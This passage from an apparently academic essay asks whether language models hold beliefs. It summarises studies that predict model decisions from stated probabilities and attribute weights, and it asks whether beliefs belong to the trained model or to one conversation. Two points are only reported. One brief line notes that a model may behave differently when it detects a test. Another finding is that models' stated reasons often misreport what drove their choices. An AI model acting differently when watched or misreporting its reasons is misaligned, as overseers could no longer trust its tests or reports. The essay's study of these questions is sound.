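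logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0, where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model takes the action that would make sense if the statement were true, such as voting against the suspected werewolf. The number βⱼ measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and αⱼ shifts the point at which the model becomes more likely than not to take that action. If αⱼ and βⱼ are both 2, for example, this point is logit(z) = −1, or z ≈ 0.27. αⱼ and βⱼ stay fixed while z changes from case to case.

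Because βⱼ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without such restrictions, the test would be trivial, because a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour.

The researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from the model's judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance is 50%, and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse. Giving each case two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference, so the results give no evidence that the models held separate beliefs for different kinds of question.

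For the best models, the predictions also held for a setting and a type of decision that the researchers had left out when they estimated α and β. A description of earlier answers couldn't have predicted these new ones.

A stated probability was a good measure of belief in the strongest models. On its own, it gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. It predicted what weaker models would do much less well.

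The study also shows how one belief can lead to decisions that look inconsistent. Suppose a bet wins r points if a statement is true and loses one point if it is false. If p is the probability that the statement is true, the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, it makes sense to bet if p is above one third. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a bet, as an instruction to act above a certain probability, and as a choice between two kinds of error, each with a penalty. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was a bet, while the strongest models mostly treated the three versions alike. So before we say that a model has two beliefs about Back, we should check whether it has one belief and applies different thresholds.

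They did not vary the names of the people or things in their cases, but we could adapt their method to do so. Suppose a model accepts bets that Guetta is a DJ at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, but accepts only the 5% bet when the same man is called Back. If the model has one degree of belief that he is a DJ and applies the same thresholds under both names, it must make the same four decisions under each. With one number, we can therefore correctly predict at most five of the eight decisions. With a separate number for each name, such as 0.95 for Guetta and 0.07 for Back, we can predict all eight.

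Two numbers will almost always fit old answers at least as well as one, so we would compare their predictions on new questions. We could then also separate quizzes from conversations and see whether the predictions improved again.

### Choices and stated reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also predict behaviour, and they ask whether models can report what drives their choices. The title refers to Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on patterns in outward behaviour and not on what a system is made of. Freedman and Toni tested four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety.

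The researchers used 400 problems in each subject area to estimate how much weight a model gave to each attribute. An attribute with weight β contributes βd to the choice, where d is the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is two levels better than drug B on efficacy and one level worse on safety, efficacy contributes 3 and safety −1. If the other attributes are equal, the model should choose A, mainly because of efficacy.

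These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems. But the attribute a model named as most important was the most important one according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. The mistakes weren't completely arbitrary, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. Some of the disagreement may also come from the estimated weights, which Freedman and Toni present as a reconstruction and not as the true cause of each choice.

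The results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model may be better at reporting how likely it thinks something is than why it made a choice, and people often have the same difficulty. The weights are also closer to preferences than to beliefs about facts. If a model denies that Back is a DJ, we would probably learn more by asking it how likely he is to be one, and offering it bets, than by asking it to explain its denial.

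### What internal evidence adds

Friedman and Duede argue that research on what models believe should start with behaviour across many contexts. If a model's beliefs are fragmented, each context may bring out a different one. It is hard to see how a probe alone would reveal this, or how it would distinguish believing a statement from merely accepting it.

In one case from neuroscience, observing how fish behave helped scientists work out what to look for inside them. Weakly electric fish change their electric fields when they meet, so that the fields don't interfere with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that hunting involved signals that reach only a small part of the body. They then applied such signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have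 missed.

Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment and list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. In the Guetta example, we could compare a base model with a chatbot, rephrase the question, let the model search the web, and ask the question after a long discussion of house music. We should also look at what the model does. A model that denies that Back is a DJ but searches for his tour dates before rejecting him seems less sure than its words suggest.

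Internal evidence is still useful, because a model with one record of Guetta and a model with two matching records might give the same answers to every question we thought to ask. Editing a fact about Guetta and then asking about Back could help us tell the two models apart and predict how each would respond to new information about Guetta.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Friedman and Duede note, so its behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Internal evidence could help show whether it processes the same question differently in the two settings. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter has only behaviour to go on, with Lewis, whose interpreter may use all the physical facts about a believer. We rarely have anything close to all those facts about a person, but a model's developers can record every activation. Even someone who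 thinks belief depends only on behaviour can use this information, because it helps predict what the model would do in untested situations.

### Whether to divide the believer

The discussion so far has assumed that a single believer, the trained model, gives all the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of these answers may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They consider the reply that each session creates a separate agent. On this view, if a model writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another, the chess player wants to win and has no interest in poetry. They also consider the opposite reply, that a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

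Smolin and Wilder measured how much a single conversation matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they repeatedly asked for a probability. They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

share = variance between pieces / (variance between pieces + variance within pieces)

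Suppose the answers average 0.3 after one line of reasoning and 0.7 after another. Each average is 0.2 from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.2², or 0.04. If answers after the same line of reasoning also have a variance of 0.04, differences between the lines account for half of the total variance. Smolin and Wilder typically found a share of about half. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same line as the decision.

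These results suggest that a model starts separate conversations with similar beliefs, which come from its weights, and that reasoning can then lead it to different beliefs in different conversations. So it can make sense to attribute some beliefs to the trained model and others to a single conversation. Egan raises, but leaves open, the similar question of how divided a person's beliefs could be before we should speak of several believers, or of none.

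Attributing each belief to a single conversation, rather than to the model as a whole, sometimes removes a conflict. Suppose one user gives a model a festival programme that lists Jack Back as a DJ, and another gives it a false biography saying that he has never worked as one. The model says he is a DJ in the first conversation and denies it in the second. Each answer is reasonable given the evidence in that conversation, and the different evidence explains why the answers differ. No single believer holds both beliefs, and the trained model may have no view about Back.

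Now suppose that two new conversations contain only the question, one with each of Guetta's names. Saying again that there are two believers, each consistent, would rename the conflict without explaining it, because neither believer has evidence that the other lacks and the same weights produced both answers. We would still have to explain why those weights lead from "David Guetta" to "DJ" and from "Jack Back" to a denial.

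We can check this by asking both questions in one conversation. If the model still affirms that Guetta is a DJ and denies that Back is one, both views belong to the same conversation, and we could separate them only by dividing that conversation too. If the model corrects itself, the conflict is resolved there but may reappear in the next conversation. To predict the answer about Back in a new conversation, we therefore need a description of the trained model, including its tendency to give conflicting answers.

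The same test applies to the characters a model plays. Wilder asks whether a model that plays different personas is best seen as a platform that simulates several agents, or as one agent with its own beliefs beneath them. If the model denies that Back is a DJ because it is playing a character who knows nothing about dance music, we would expect the character to be equally ignorant about Calvin Harris, and the model to answer differently once it stopped playing the part. But if our only evidence for the character is the model's odd answer about Back, assuming a character doesn't explain that answer or help us predict others.
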